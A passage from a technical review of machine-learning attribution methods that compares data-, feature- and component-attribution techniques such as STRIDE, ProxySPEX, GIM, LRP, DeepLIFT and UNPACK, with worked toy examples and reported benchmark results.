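They propose two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE aims for the smallest total squared error in the scores, and SPELL aims for a high LDS. The results for 500 CIFAR-10 test photos, with 1% of the training data dropped, are these:

| Method | Backward passes | Relative error in the scores | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
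| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

With 100 passes, MAGE recovers the scores much more accurately than SPELL but predicts retraining less well, because influence scores are vastly larger for some test photos than for others. In a set of 1,000 photos, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for over 99% of the scores' total squared size. With 500 passes for that set, MAGE recovered the scores almost exactly for the half of the photos with the largest scores and poorly for the other half, but the LDS counts every photo equally. The exact scores had an LDS of 0.88 even in the quarter of photos with the smallest scores, so small scores are still informative.

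Both methods are much less accurate than MAGIC. For explaining 50 particular outputs, running MAGIC on each one is still the better choice. For larger sets of outputs, it is unclear whether SPELL is better than TRAK or EK-FAC, because Chen and colleagues compared it only with other ways of choosing combinations.

### STRIDE and the pre-training of language models

Repeated training takes the most computation when a language model learns from billions of words. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the general design of datamodels but replace each retrained model with a small add-on:

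1. Choose random, overlapping subsets of the training texts.
2. For each subset, train a "steering operator", which reads the activations of the finished model and shifts its output. The training rewards better predictions on the texts in the subset and penalises changes on other texts.
3. Apply each operator to a test query and record the change in loss.
4. Use lasso to find a small number of training texts whose scores add up to the recorded changes.

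Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the results of retraining on subsets, but the procedure uses no retrained models. It is therefore an assumption that the operators approximate retraining, and the LDS tests this assumption.

Dagli and colleagues trained four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and obtained true outputs for 256 subsets. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18. The next best method, AirRep, which learns to compare texts by their representations, scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models. LoGRA, an influence-function method, scored 0.11 to 0.13, and word overlap scored 0.08 to 0.10. For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, while they estimate that LoGRA would take 52 hours and AirRep 116.

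STRIDE was the most accurate method in this comparison, but its score of 0.17 is a weak correlation. Noise may partly explain the low score. If *κ* were as large as for CIFAR-10 and each subset had only one training run, a measured 0.17 would correspond to about 0.35 without noise. Part of STRIDE's advantage comes from a term in its objective that pushes the operators towards effects that add up across texts, which is the same structure that the LDS checks. Without this term, the score for the largest model fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

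The results for fine-tuning were mixed. On a 500-million-parameter model, STRIDE had the highest LDS for two instruction datasets, and AirRep had the highest for a third, FLAN, and for SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. On SafeRLHF, AirRep scored 0.46 and STRIDE scored 0.40, but these scores are based on only five subsets. Vary and colleagues' correction for small numbers of subsets would raise STRIDE's score to 0.48. Averaging over 500 test queries doesn't remove much of the uncertainty, because all the queries share the same five subsets.

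Dagli and colleagues also tested targeted deletion, which the LDS does not measure. For small image and tabular datasets, they removed the training examples with the highest scores for a prediction and retrained the model. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and a Parkinson's disease dataset, removing STRIDE's top examples lowered the model's confidence much more than removing random ones. TRAK did as well as STRIDE or better on FashionMNIST.

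Another experiment used scores to choose 1,000 of FLAN's 100,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned a new model on each selection. Models trained on random selections averaged 43.0 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. STRIDE's and AirRep's selections both gave 49.7, and LoGRA's gave 49.9. Selecting by simple word overlap gave 49.5, so it was almost as useful here as the methods that best predicted retraining, although it could hardly predict retraining. Its LDS on FLAN was only 0.03, compared with 0.19 for STRIDE.

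## Experiments that use one method on several targets or link two targets

If Zhang and colleagues are right that the three kinds of attribution share techniques, a method designed for one target should also work on another. The broadest attempt to show this uses SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and its successor ProxySPEX. Researchers designed SPEX to find interactions between parts of an input, such as words, and later also applied ProxySPEX to training photos and attention heads.

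### How ProxySPEX finds interactions

A 100-word text contains about 75 million groups of five words, so measuring every interaction is impractical. Kang and colleagues assumed that only a few interactions matter when they built SPEX. It chooses masks so that each output mixes many possible interactions in a known pattern, then uses a decoding method from communications engineering to recover the few large ones. SPEX can handle about 1,000 words, but even a 100-word text requires about 20,000 runs of the model.

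Butler and colleagues cut this number about tenfold with ProxySPEX, which has five steps:

1. Mask random sets of words and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. These are many small decision trees whose predictions add up, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, one for each group of words, and keep the largest. About 200 are usually enough.
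4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs, if that improves predictions for masks left out of the fit.
5. Convert the coefficients into Shapley values, Banzhaf values or interaction scores.

The Fourier expansion is

*v*(*S*) = Σ_*T* *F*(*T*) (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*|,

where the sum runs over all groups *T*, and the sign of each term flips whenever another member of *T* joins *S*.

Step 3 needs no further runs of the model. It works upwards from the leaves of each tree. At each split, it averages the two branches' coefficients for each group of words, and half their difference becomes the coefficient of that group plus the tested word. For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, a tree can test *a*, then *b*, then *c*. At the split on *c*, the branches predict 2 without *c* and 8 with it, so the constant is 5 and the coefficient of {*c*} is −3. After the splits on *b* and *a*, the coefficients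 are −1.75 for *a*, −0.75 each for *b* and *c*, 0.75 for each pair and −0.75 for the group of all three.

An element's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient, which gives 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. To get its Shapley value, we divide the coefficient of each odd-sized group containing the element by the group's size, add the results and multiply by −2. For *a*, this is −2 × (−1.75 − 0.25) = 4.

Butler and colleagues chose trees because the interactions they found were hierarchical. When a group of words had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word also had a large coefficient. Part of this pattern comes from the Fourier expansion. For example, the term 6*abc* is a pure three-way interaction, but it produces coefficients of the same size for every smaller group. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do worse when the large coefficients have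 no such hierarchy.

### Words and images

One experiment compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, which gives each element a single score, on four tasks: film reviews, two kinds of reading-comprehension question, and images with captions. It measured R², the share of the variation in outputs that a fitted function explains, on 1,000 new masks per input. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher on average. The lasso stopped improving as more masks were used to fit it, because single scores cannot represent interactions between elements.

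New random masks resemble those used for fitting, an advantage COAR also had in its tests. A removal test is more independent of the fitting data. Butler and colleagues used each fitted function to choose the words or patches whose removal should change the output most, then removed them. Removing those chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso.

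Interactions between words can also explain errors that scores for single words can't. In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues describe a version of the trolley problem in which one answer is clearly right. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, chose it only 8% of the time. SHAP gave the highest scores to the individual uses of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. SPEX found an interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors, possibly because the text no longer resembled the familiar dilemma. Replacing four other words as a control would show how much of the effect depends on these four.

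### Training photos

For training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 image classifiers from the datamodels experiments, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. They fitted ProxySPEX to the outputs for 60 test photos and looked for redundancy and synergy among training photos of the same class as the test photo. Photos are redundant if they help less together than their separate effects suggest, and synergistic if they help more. For photos of other classes, which usually lower the score, the signs are reversed.

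The redundant groups mostly contained near-copies, while the synergistic groups were more varied. The synergistic group for one car included a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe.

The evidence consists almost entirely of such pictures. Butler and colleagues did not retrain classifiers without the groups they found, or test whether ProxySPEX predicted the outputs of new classifiers better than the original lasso datamodels did. They acknowledge that their rule for finding synergy is imperfect. For one frog image, it selected redundant photos of birds.

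A numerical test matters more here than for text, because some pairs of training photos will seem to interact by chance. There are about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and training adds noise to the outputs. The 300,000 classifiers are also few for 50,000 photos. As a rough guide, such a fit needs *n* log₂ *n* samples, and the text experiments used at least five times as many relative to that number.

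### Attention heads

The evidence for components is stronger because Butler and colleagues tested their results by pruning, or permanently removing parts of a model. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions about American history. The model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and each experiment covered three layers, or 96 heads. They ablated 5,000 random sets of heads, recorded the accuracy on 120 questions each time, and used ProxySPEX and the lasso to choose which heads to keep. One experiment took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

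On the remaining 111 questions, selections made with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those made with the lasso at every level of pruning, for early, middle and late layers. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size. Some pruned models were more accurate than the full one. Each question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences could be due to chance, but the ranking was consistent.

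Butler and colleagues also found that interactions between heads became more important in deeper layers, especially among heads in the same layer. The ablation may have created some of these interactions. After zeroing some heads, they scaled up the others in that layer to compensate, so each head's effect depended on how many others in its layer remained. This could inflate interactions within layers relative to those across layers, though it doesn't obviously explain why interactions became more important with depth.

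### What the transfer shows

ProxySPEX uses only the values *v*(*S*), so it can also run on heads and training photos. The experiments test whether the large interactions are few and hierarchical enough for the method to find them. Butler and colleagues measured this directly for text and images. The pruning results support the idea that this holds for heads, but for training photos it remains mostly an assumption.

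The scores also measure different things. A word's score explains one prediction of a fixed model, while a training photo's score describes what newly trained models would output for one test photo. The heads' scores describe accuracy over 120 questions in a damaged model. Sharing an algorithm doesn't make these scores comparable, but it is a good reason to share software and sampling schemes.

### GIM

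Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* to correct gradients that underestimate the importance of interacting components. GIM was applied first to components and then to features, which is easier because a word's numerical representation is the first set of activations in the network.

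Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information, and ignores a third. Lowering the raw score of either word shifts attention to the other, so the output doesn't change. Lowering both scores shifts attention to the third word and does change it. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It is another case of the redundant pair, and they prove that the gradient nearly vanishes there. For raw score *a*ⱼ it is

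∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σ_*k* *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ),

where *z* is the output, *s*ₖ is the share of attention that word *k* receives, and *g*ₖ is the effect on the output of a small increase in that share. If the words with large shares all have the same *g*, only words with tiny shares contribute to the sum.

GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Flatter attention.** It recomputes the attention shares with smaller differences between the raw scores. If these are 5, 5 and 0, halving them raises the third word's share from 0.3% to 4%, so the gradient no longer almost disappears.
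- **Fixed normalisation.** Networks rescale their activations at each layer, so removing one component boosts the rest. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Divided products.** If *X* = 3 and the network computes 4*X* × 5*X* = 180, gradient × input gives 360, twice the true effect of setting *X* to zero. GIM divides the gradient by two.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM's circuits of connections scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. Matryoshka attribution has since scored much higher. GIM's lead over the other two methods depends on a score that rises when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, GIM did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

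Edin and colleagues then used the same backward pass to score words, with seven language models and six datasets. They measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the top-scoring words and when they kept only those words. GIM did best in most cases and AttnLRP in several others. On film reviews with a small Llama model, for example, GIM scored 0.71 on the removal measure, AttnLRP 0.69 and Integrated Gradients 0.28.

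This is good evidence that a correction can work for both targets, but parts of this one came from earlier work on feature attribution. The rule for products comes from AttnLRP, and fixed normalisation from an earlier method of the same type. Edin and colleagues added the flatter attention themselves. When they removed one change at a time, removing the rule for products usually hurt results most, while removing the flatter attention often made little difference. They ran this comparison only on words, but expected the results to hold for circuits because both use the same gradients.

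GIM estimates the effect of changing all the interacting attention scores at once. Someone who plans to change only one score needs its separate effect, and Edin and colleagues accept that whether their correction is appropriate depends on the causal question.

### Which part of which training image

Other researchers combine data and feature attribution in one score. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) look for the regions of training images that affected a prediction. They start with Grad-Cos, which scores a training image by the angle between its loss gradient and the test image's. They then treat that score as the output to explain, take its gradient with respect to each pixel of the training image, and smooth the result with SmoothGrad.

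The maps depend on the test image. In a training photo of a dog and a person, the dog's region mattered most when the test photo showed a dog, and the person's region mattered most when it showed a person.

Combining data and feature attribution can reveal a shortcut that ordinary feature attribution misses. Bacha and George added a red square to training photos of sheep, but not to photos of cows. The classifier then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since the test photo contained no square. Grad-Cos selected training photos of sheep with the square, and the pixel map located the square in them. The same approach could explain errors on reviews that mention neither of the actors whose names Eshuijs and colleagues planted.

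The numerical test of the maps was to keep only some pixels of a CIFAR-10 training image, take one extra training step on it, and measure the change in test loss. With the top 20% of pixels, the loss fell by 0.08 on average, while with a random 20% it rose by 0.08. The top pixels kept a clear advantage over random ones for up to 60% of pixels. Grad-Cos is derived from the effect of one small training step, so the test closely matches the method. It doesn't show that these pixels mattered during the original training.

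The idea also predates the proposal to unify attribution. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov had already combined the two kinds of score for text, and so had Pezeshkpour and colleagues after them. In 2017, Koh and Liang calculated the influence of single pixels in order to corrupt training data.

### Tracing attention heads to training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect components to training examples. They mainly study induction heads, which help a language model repeat patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". Their method replaces the test loss in the influence function with a probe *p*, a measure of how well the head does this job. The score of training sample *z* is

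−∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*p*,

where all the derivatives are with respect to that head's own weights, and EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian. A positive score means that *z* should strengthen the head.

They tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, for which the training data and its order are public. They reran the part of training in which the heads form, ignoring or duplicating high-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total. Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating equal numbers of random samples had almost no effect. These controls make the experiment much stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples.

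Many of the top samples were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated letters. Samples selected for one induction head also affected the others, which suggests that the scores identify data that affects the mechanism in general. Chen and colleagues then had a language model write programs that generate similar patterns. Adding this synthetic data had raised the head scores 10% to 16% by the end of the test period. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the largest model more than patterns found with the largest model did.

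In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the high-scoring samples affected when a head formed much more than whether it did. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without those samples, and they still developed somewhat when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in one period. Chen and colleagues describe the high-scoring samples as necessary for the heads to develop, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Leave-one-out scores based only on the final model could entirely miss the effect on timing.

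The models also benefited more from earlier text when predicting later words if the heads were strengthened, and less if they were weakened. This supports the long-standing view that induction heads contribute to learning from context. But repetitive training text might also improve that ability through other components, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible. Their scores also leave out indirect effects, such as that of a sample that trains an earlier head the induction head depends on.

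### Tracing refusals

This approach needs a component whose function researchers already understand, which rarely exists for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore explained a surrogate, a linear regression that predicts the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins its answer with "I can't". Its inputs are 75 of the model's internal features, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took a single training step and estimated how the regression's coefficients would change.

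The step can change the coefficients by altering either the features' activity or the probability of refusal, and the method separates these two causes. It also reveals side effects, such as when training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and features for requests about religious and ethnic groups.

The surrogate's accuracy limits what these scores can explain. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the surrogate predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%. The gap was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where the surrogate's accuracy was 63.9% and guessing would give 50%.

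Habibi and colleagues also removed examples whose main effects seemed unintended and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on 200 prompts was 79.5% with all the examples, 80.0% after automatic removal and 84.0% when people reviewed the flagged examples. The original model scored 85.0%, although it refused fewer harmful requests. They did not run a control that removed the same number of examples at random, so the gain may come from having fewer examples or a different mix. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for induction heads.

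### Have researchers filled the empty cells?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* provides a second-order gradient method for components, which Zhang and colleagues' table lacked. The method adds ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ* to the attribution patching estimate, where *δ* is the change in a component's activation and *H* is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full Hessian. For large changes, the method divides *δ* into several steps and applies a correction at each one. For the saturated attention head, where a single correction helped little, the method predicts a fall of 48.4 percentage points with five steps, close to the true 49.9.

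With five steps, the method cut the error of attribution patching by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the hardest of the smaller-model settings, it was more accurate than Integrated Gradients with less than a third of the computation. The paper also criticises AtP\* and GIM for correcting only local curvature, when most of the error comes from how later layers respond.

The paper was motivated by the error of attribution patching, but it also cites Integrated Hessians and influence functions as evidence that curvature is useful and practical to compute. This is at least partly the kind of borrowing that Zhang and colleagues predicted. However, the Hessian here corrects the estimated effect of a single component, which differs from its uses in the other two columns.

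The other empty cell for component attribution was game-theoretic values besides Shapley's. ProxySPEX arguably filled it in 2025, because any ProxySPEX fit to attention heads also gives their Banzhaf values. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied interactions further by measuring all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, but some heads that had almost no effect when patched individually contributed substantially in pairs.

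*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy in Attention* (2026) calculates Harsanyi dividends (the weights of the simple group functions in Shapley's proof) for heads, so it seems to fill the cell too. But its value function measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are, not the model's output, so the results aren't attribution scores in the usual sense. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measures performance but still uses the Shapley value.

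Butler and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues' paper most explicitly, citing it when they recast data and component attribution as feature attribution, though SPEX itself came from signal processing. Chen and colleagues cite *A Survey of Data Attribution*, which Zhang and Lakkaraju co-wrote, on the need to connect data attribution with mechanistic interpretability.

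## Methods that do not fit the three families

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation, gradients and linear approximation don't cover every attribution method. The four exceptions they name are tree surrogates for features, simulated training and reinforcement learning for training data, and sparse autoencoders for components. They say their classification still "captures the majority of representative methods".

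How much an exception matters depends on what its scores mean. There are three possibilities:

- **Removal by other means.** The method estimates how the output changes when elements are absent, but with a technique outside the three families.
- **A different question.** The scores describe something else, such as how closely a training text resembles the output.
- **Different elements.** The method redefines the parts to be scored, and an ordinary method can then score them.

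A new way of estimating the effect of removing an element needs only another row in Zhang and colleagues' table. A method that measures something else may not belong in the table, and one that redefines the elements changes what the columns mean.

### The four exceptions

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree. Sokol and Flach illustrate the need for a tree with a photo that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME divides the photo into 11 segments and gives the top two scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The top segment alone, with all others hidden, yields 77%, and adding the second raises this only to 81%. The two segments largely substitute for each other, which a weighted sum can't express. Some of the 77% may come from the hidden segments, because LIME fills them with their average colour, which leaves outlines visible. When the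 hidden segments are filled with black instead, the classifier prefers "Siberian husky".

LIMEtree uses the same kind of on/off samples as LIME to estimate the effect of removing segments, but it fits a tree instead of a linear model. Each split tests whether one segment is present, and each leaf predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, a tree that tests *a*, then *b*, then *c* has four leaves, with values of 0, 2, 2 and 8, and makes no errors, while the best linear fit has a total squared error of 18. A user can also see from the tree what would happen without *b*, or which change would flip a label. However, matching every selection of 11 segments may take 2,048 leaves, which is too many to read, and a tree gives no single score per element until someone chooses a summary such as the Shapley value.

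So does GPTfluence, which Chai and colleagues introduced in 2024 to avoid retraining language models. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, GPTfluence records several training runs, including the examples in each batch and the test loss after it, and trains a simulator to predict the next loss from earlier ones. In the simplest case,

next loss = *α* × previous loss + *β*,

where *α* and *β* depend on the examples in the batch. If the loss is 4, a batch with *α* = 0.9 and *β* = −0.1 lowers it to 3.5. The simulator works out each example's part in *α* and *β* by comparing its embedding with the test example's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, here produced by a separate model such as BERT. Simulating the run without a review then takes the place of retraining. But if the embedding model represents two reviews identically, they get the same influence, even if the network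 in training treats them differently.

DVRL uses reinforcement learning because each training example is either included or excluded, so gradient descent can't optimize the selection directly. It samples subsets of the training data and raises the selection probabilities of examples in the subsets that performed well.

DVRL is closely related to the game-theoretic scores. If it trained a fresh predictor on every selection, its expected reward would be Owen's multilinear extension *F*, and the average gradient for each probability would be the example's expected marginal contribution. With all probabilities at ½, the gradients for the toy function would be the Banzhaf values, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. But training continues until all three probabilities reach 1, so the final values no longer show that *a* contributes more. DVRL measures the effect of removing examples during training, but its final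 probabilities indicate only which examples to keep.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity *h* as a sum of learned directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is a direction and *f*ᵢ says how strongly it is present. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps most of the *f*ᵢ at zero for any one input. There are usually more directions than neurons, and researchers hope that each one stands for a recognisable concept. Zhang and colleagues don't count this as component attribution in the strict sense, because it finds new components without scoring any. Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits add the scoring, using attribution patching or Integrated Gradients on the learned features.

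Redefining the elements can change the scores a lot. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 1, and the output is ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1) = 1. Ablating either neuron reduces the output to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1 and the scores add up to 2. If an autoencoder replaces the two neurons with one feature that means "both active", that feature's score is 1 and no interaction is left to divide. Other elements' scores can change too. In the toy function, merging *b* and *c* into one element raises the Shapley value of *a* from 4 to 5, although the model and the method are the same.

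### Do most methods fit?

Only four of the nearly 50 entries in Zhang and colleagues' table are exceptions, but this count means little because they chose the entries themselves and five are versions of the influence function. A count would be informative only if somebody else had compiled the list for another purpose.

Deng and colleagues name six feature attribution methods in their separate back-propagation family, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and two of DeepLIFT. Zhang and colleagues discuss LRP and DeepLIFT only in an appendix. They treat both as generalisations of gradient methods because both equal gradient × input in certain networks, so their argument depends on how common those networks are.

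### Rules for passing credit backwards

LRP works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it. The basic version, ε-LRP, divides the credit in proportion to each one's activity times the connecting weight. A small constant, *ε*, prevents division by zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that both methods amount to gradient × input with an altered gradient. Wherever the chain rule calls for the slope of an activation function *f* at its input *z*, they use something else:

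| Method | Replacement for the slope *f*′(*z*) |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | none |
| ε-LRP | *f*(*z*) / *z* |
| DeepLIFT | (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z̄*)) / (*z* − *z̄*) |

Here *z̄* is the value of *z* when the network receives the baseline input. DeepLIFT also multiplies by the input minus the baseline instead of the input alone.

For ReLU, *f*(*z*)/*z* equals the slope, so ε-LRP and gradient × input are identical in networks that use only ReLU. They differ for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals ½ at zero. At *z* = 0.1 its slope is about 0.25, but *f*(*z*)/*z* is 5.25, and the ratio grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with such functions, ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful result.

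DeepLIFT equals gradient × input under stricter conditions: a zero baseline, ReLU throughout and no additive constants (biases) in the network. Most trained networks have biases, which can make the two methods disagree. For example, for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which has a bias, gradient × input and ε-LRP both give 0 at *x* = 2. DeepLIFT gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect of returning *x* to 0.

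Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, but not in networks that multiply activities together. In one of their examples, ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) × ReLU(*x*₂), the output is 1 at *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Attention also multiplies activities, so AttnLRP and GIM need a special rule for products. That rule would halve both scores in this example, which restores the correct total.

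DeepLIFT and ε-LRP can therefore both serve as estimates of removal, and calling them relatives of gradient methods is reasonable. Other propagation rules are harder to defend. LRP-αβ, which Deng and colleagues describe as a slight modification of ε-LRP, handles positive and negative contributions separately. Take the review scorer that adds 3 for each "superb" and subtracts 2 for each "dull", leaving out its starting value. With two "superb"s and one "dull", the output is 4:

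| Rule | "superb" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| ε-LRP | 6 | −2 |
| LRP-αβ with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | 8 | −4 |
| LRP-αβ with *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 4, but only the first matches the effect of deleting a word. The last row gives no score to a word that lowers the output, even though the model is linear and attribution should be easy.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass through each ReLU. Zhang and colleagues list it as a first-order gradient method, though its result isn't the gradient of any particular function. For example, ReLU(*x*) and 2ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) are the same function, with a slope of 1 for positive *x*. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first expression and 2 for the second, because it discards the negative branch. This fits the earlier finding that its heat maps barely change when random values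 replace the trained weights.

### What Han and colleagues exclude

Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and LRP from local function approximation. They argue that these methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so the scores can't be an approximation of that function. The argument appears briefly in an appendix, not as a theorem, and it rules out too much of LRP, since on ReLU networks ε-LRP equals gradient × input, one of the eight methods they include.

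Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM and methods that discard the sign of the gradient, since the latter can never recover a negative coefficient. Grad-CAM weights the maps in a network's last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up into a coarse heat map. They object that it relies on gradients of raw class scores, which can be independent of the model's behaviour. Adding the same function to every class's raw score changes the gradients but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to plain gradients of a raw score, which they accept. Whether it rules out Grad-CAM depends on whether the function to explain is the raw score or the probability.

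The requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores makes sense only for input features. Two networks can compute the same function with different attention heads, and their component scores should then differ. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't meet this requirement, which is therefore an objection to using it to score words but not to using it to score heads.

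### Contributions without removal

In a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, every attention head and every layer of neurons adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The raw score for a possible next word is nearly linear in the final total. Direct logit attribution uses this to split the score into one term per component:

score of word *t* = Σ_*k* *c*ₖ · *d*ₜ,

where *c*ₖ is what component *k* wrote and *d*ₜ is the direction for word *t*. This requires only one forward pass and removes nothing. It is exact only if the final rescaling of the stream counts as a constant.

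If *a* is the late head in the toy function, and the earlier heads *b* and *c* write nothing directly towards the verdict, direct logit attribution gives 8, 0 and 0. Unlike leave-one-out scores, these add up to the output, but they don't show that *a* would write only 2 without *b* and *c*. Backup heads cause the opposite error, because a main head keeps its full score even if a backup would replace most of its effect if the main head were removed. The scores measure what each component wrote in this run, not what would happen without it.

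Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, extend this idea to earlier components and to words, with a method called UNPACK:

1. Use direct logit attribution to give each component its credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the words it read from, and a neuron layer's credit among its neurons, in proportion to what each supplied.
3. Pass each share to the earlier components that produced it. For a head, divide the share equally between its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies.
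4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input words.

UNPACK turns the model into a linear graph by keeping the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the actual run. It then uses this single graph to score both words and components in the same unit, which few methods in Zhang and colleagues' table can do.

Its scores also predicted some effects of intervention. On five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers cut the communication from single components to later ones and measured how much the predictions got worse. Within layers, the rank correlation between the graph's scores and this damage averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. The researchers also tested the word scores on 300 sentences with GPT-2 Small, deleting the highest-scoring words first in one run and the lowest-scoring first in another. The gap between the two probability curves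 was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and about zero for a random ranking.

The results for Wang and colleagues' circuit show how a component's contribution can differ from its effect. UNPACK found the three connections tested in at least 95% of cases, but it also gave high credit to components in the first layer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein reran the analysis on sentences without a repeated name, where the circuit has no role. In layers 2 to 6, the circuit's components appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources of credit. The figures for the first-layer components hardly changed, so these components seem to contribute to every sentence in much the same way. This comparison required a second set of sentences, as activation patching does.

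The three researchers criticise LRP because its scores depend on the choice of propagation rule. UNPACK also depends on choices, including the equal three-way split in step 3 and a limit on how far credit can grow when contributions cancel. The researchers report that the results were stable when they varied these choices, but UNPACK's scores don't follow from the network's structure alone.

### Similarity and information

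Another method ranks training texts by how closely they resemble the output, using shared words or embeddings. This takes little compute, but resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. A text may match an output word for word and still have a leave-one-out score near zero because the training set contains ten copies of it. If a classifier has learned a shortcut from actors' names planted in its training reviews, the reviews that most influence its output may be about quite different films.

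Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, distinguish sources that influence a statement from sources that support it. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a supporting source, even if the model never used it. Retrieval works well for finding such sources and is misleading only when someone presents the result as the cause of the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that retrieves similar training data for its outputs. They call this attribution, although a similarity ranking alone doesn't show that removing those texts would change the output.

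Retrieval and GradDot both rank training examples by a dot product, so the calculation doesn't distinguish retrieval from attribution. GradDot estimates each example's effect only because it compares loss gradients.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses removal, but measures the effect on a prediction's uncertainty. A group of training examples gets a score equal to the rise in the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, when the group is removed. Because retraining would take too long, the method replaces the network with a Gaussian process built from the network's gradients. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction.

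Suppose the model learns a single rating for all films by averaging the ratings 1, 2 and 6. If each rating is equally noisy, removing any one raises the variance of the average by half, so each has an information score of ½ ln(3/2), or about 0.20. But removing the 6 lowers the model's rating by 1.5, while removing the 2 raises it by 0.5. The information score is designed to credit examples for reducing uncertainty, so it ignores the labels and can't show which way an example pushed the output or whether its label was wrong.

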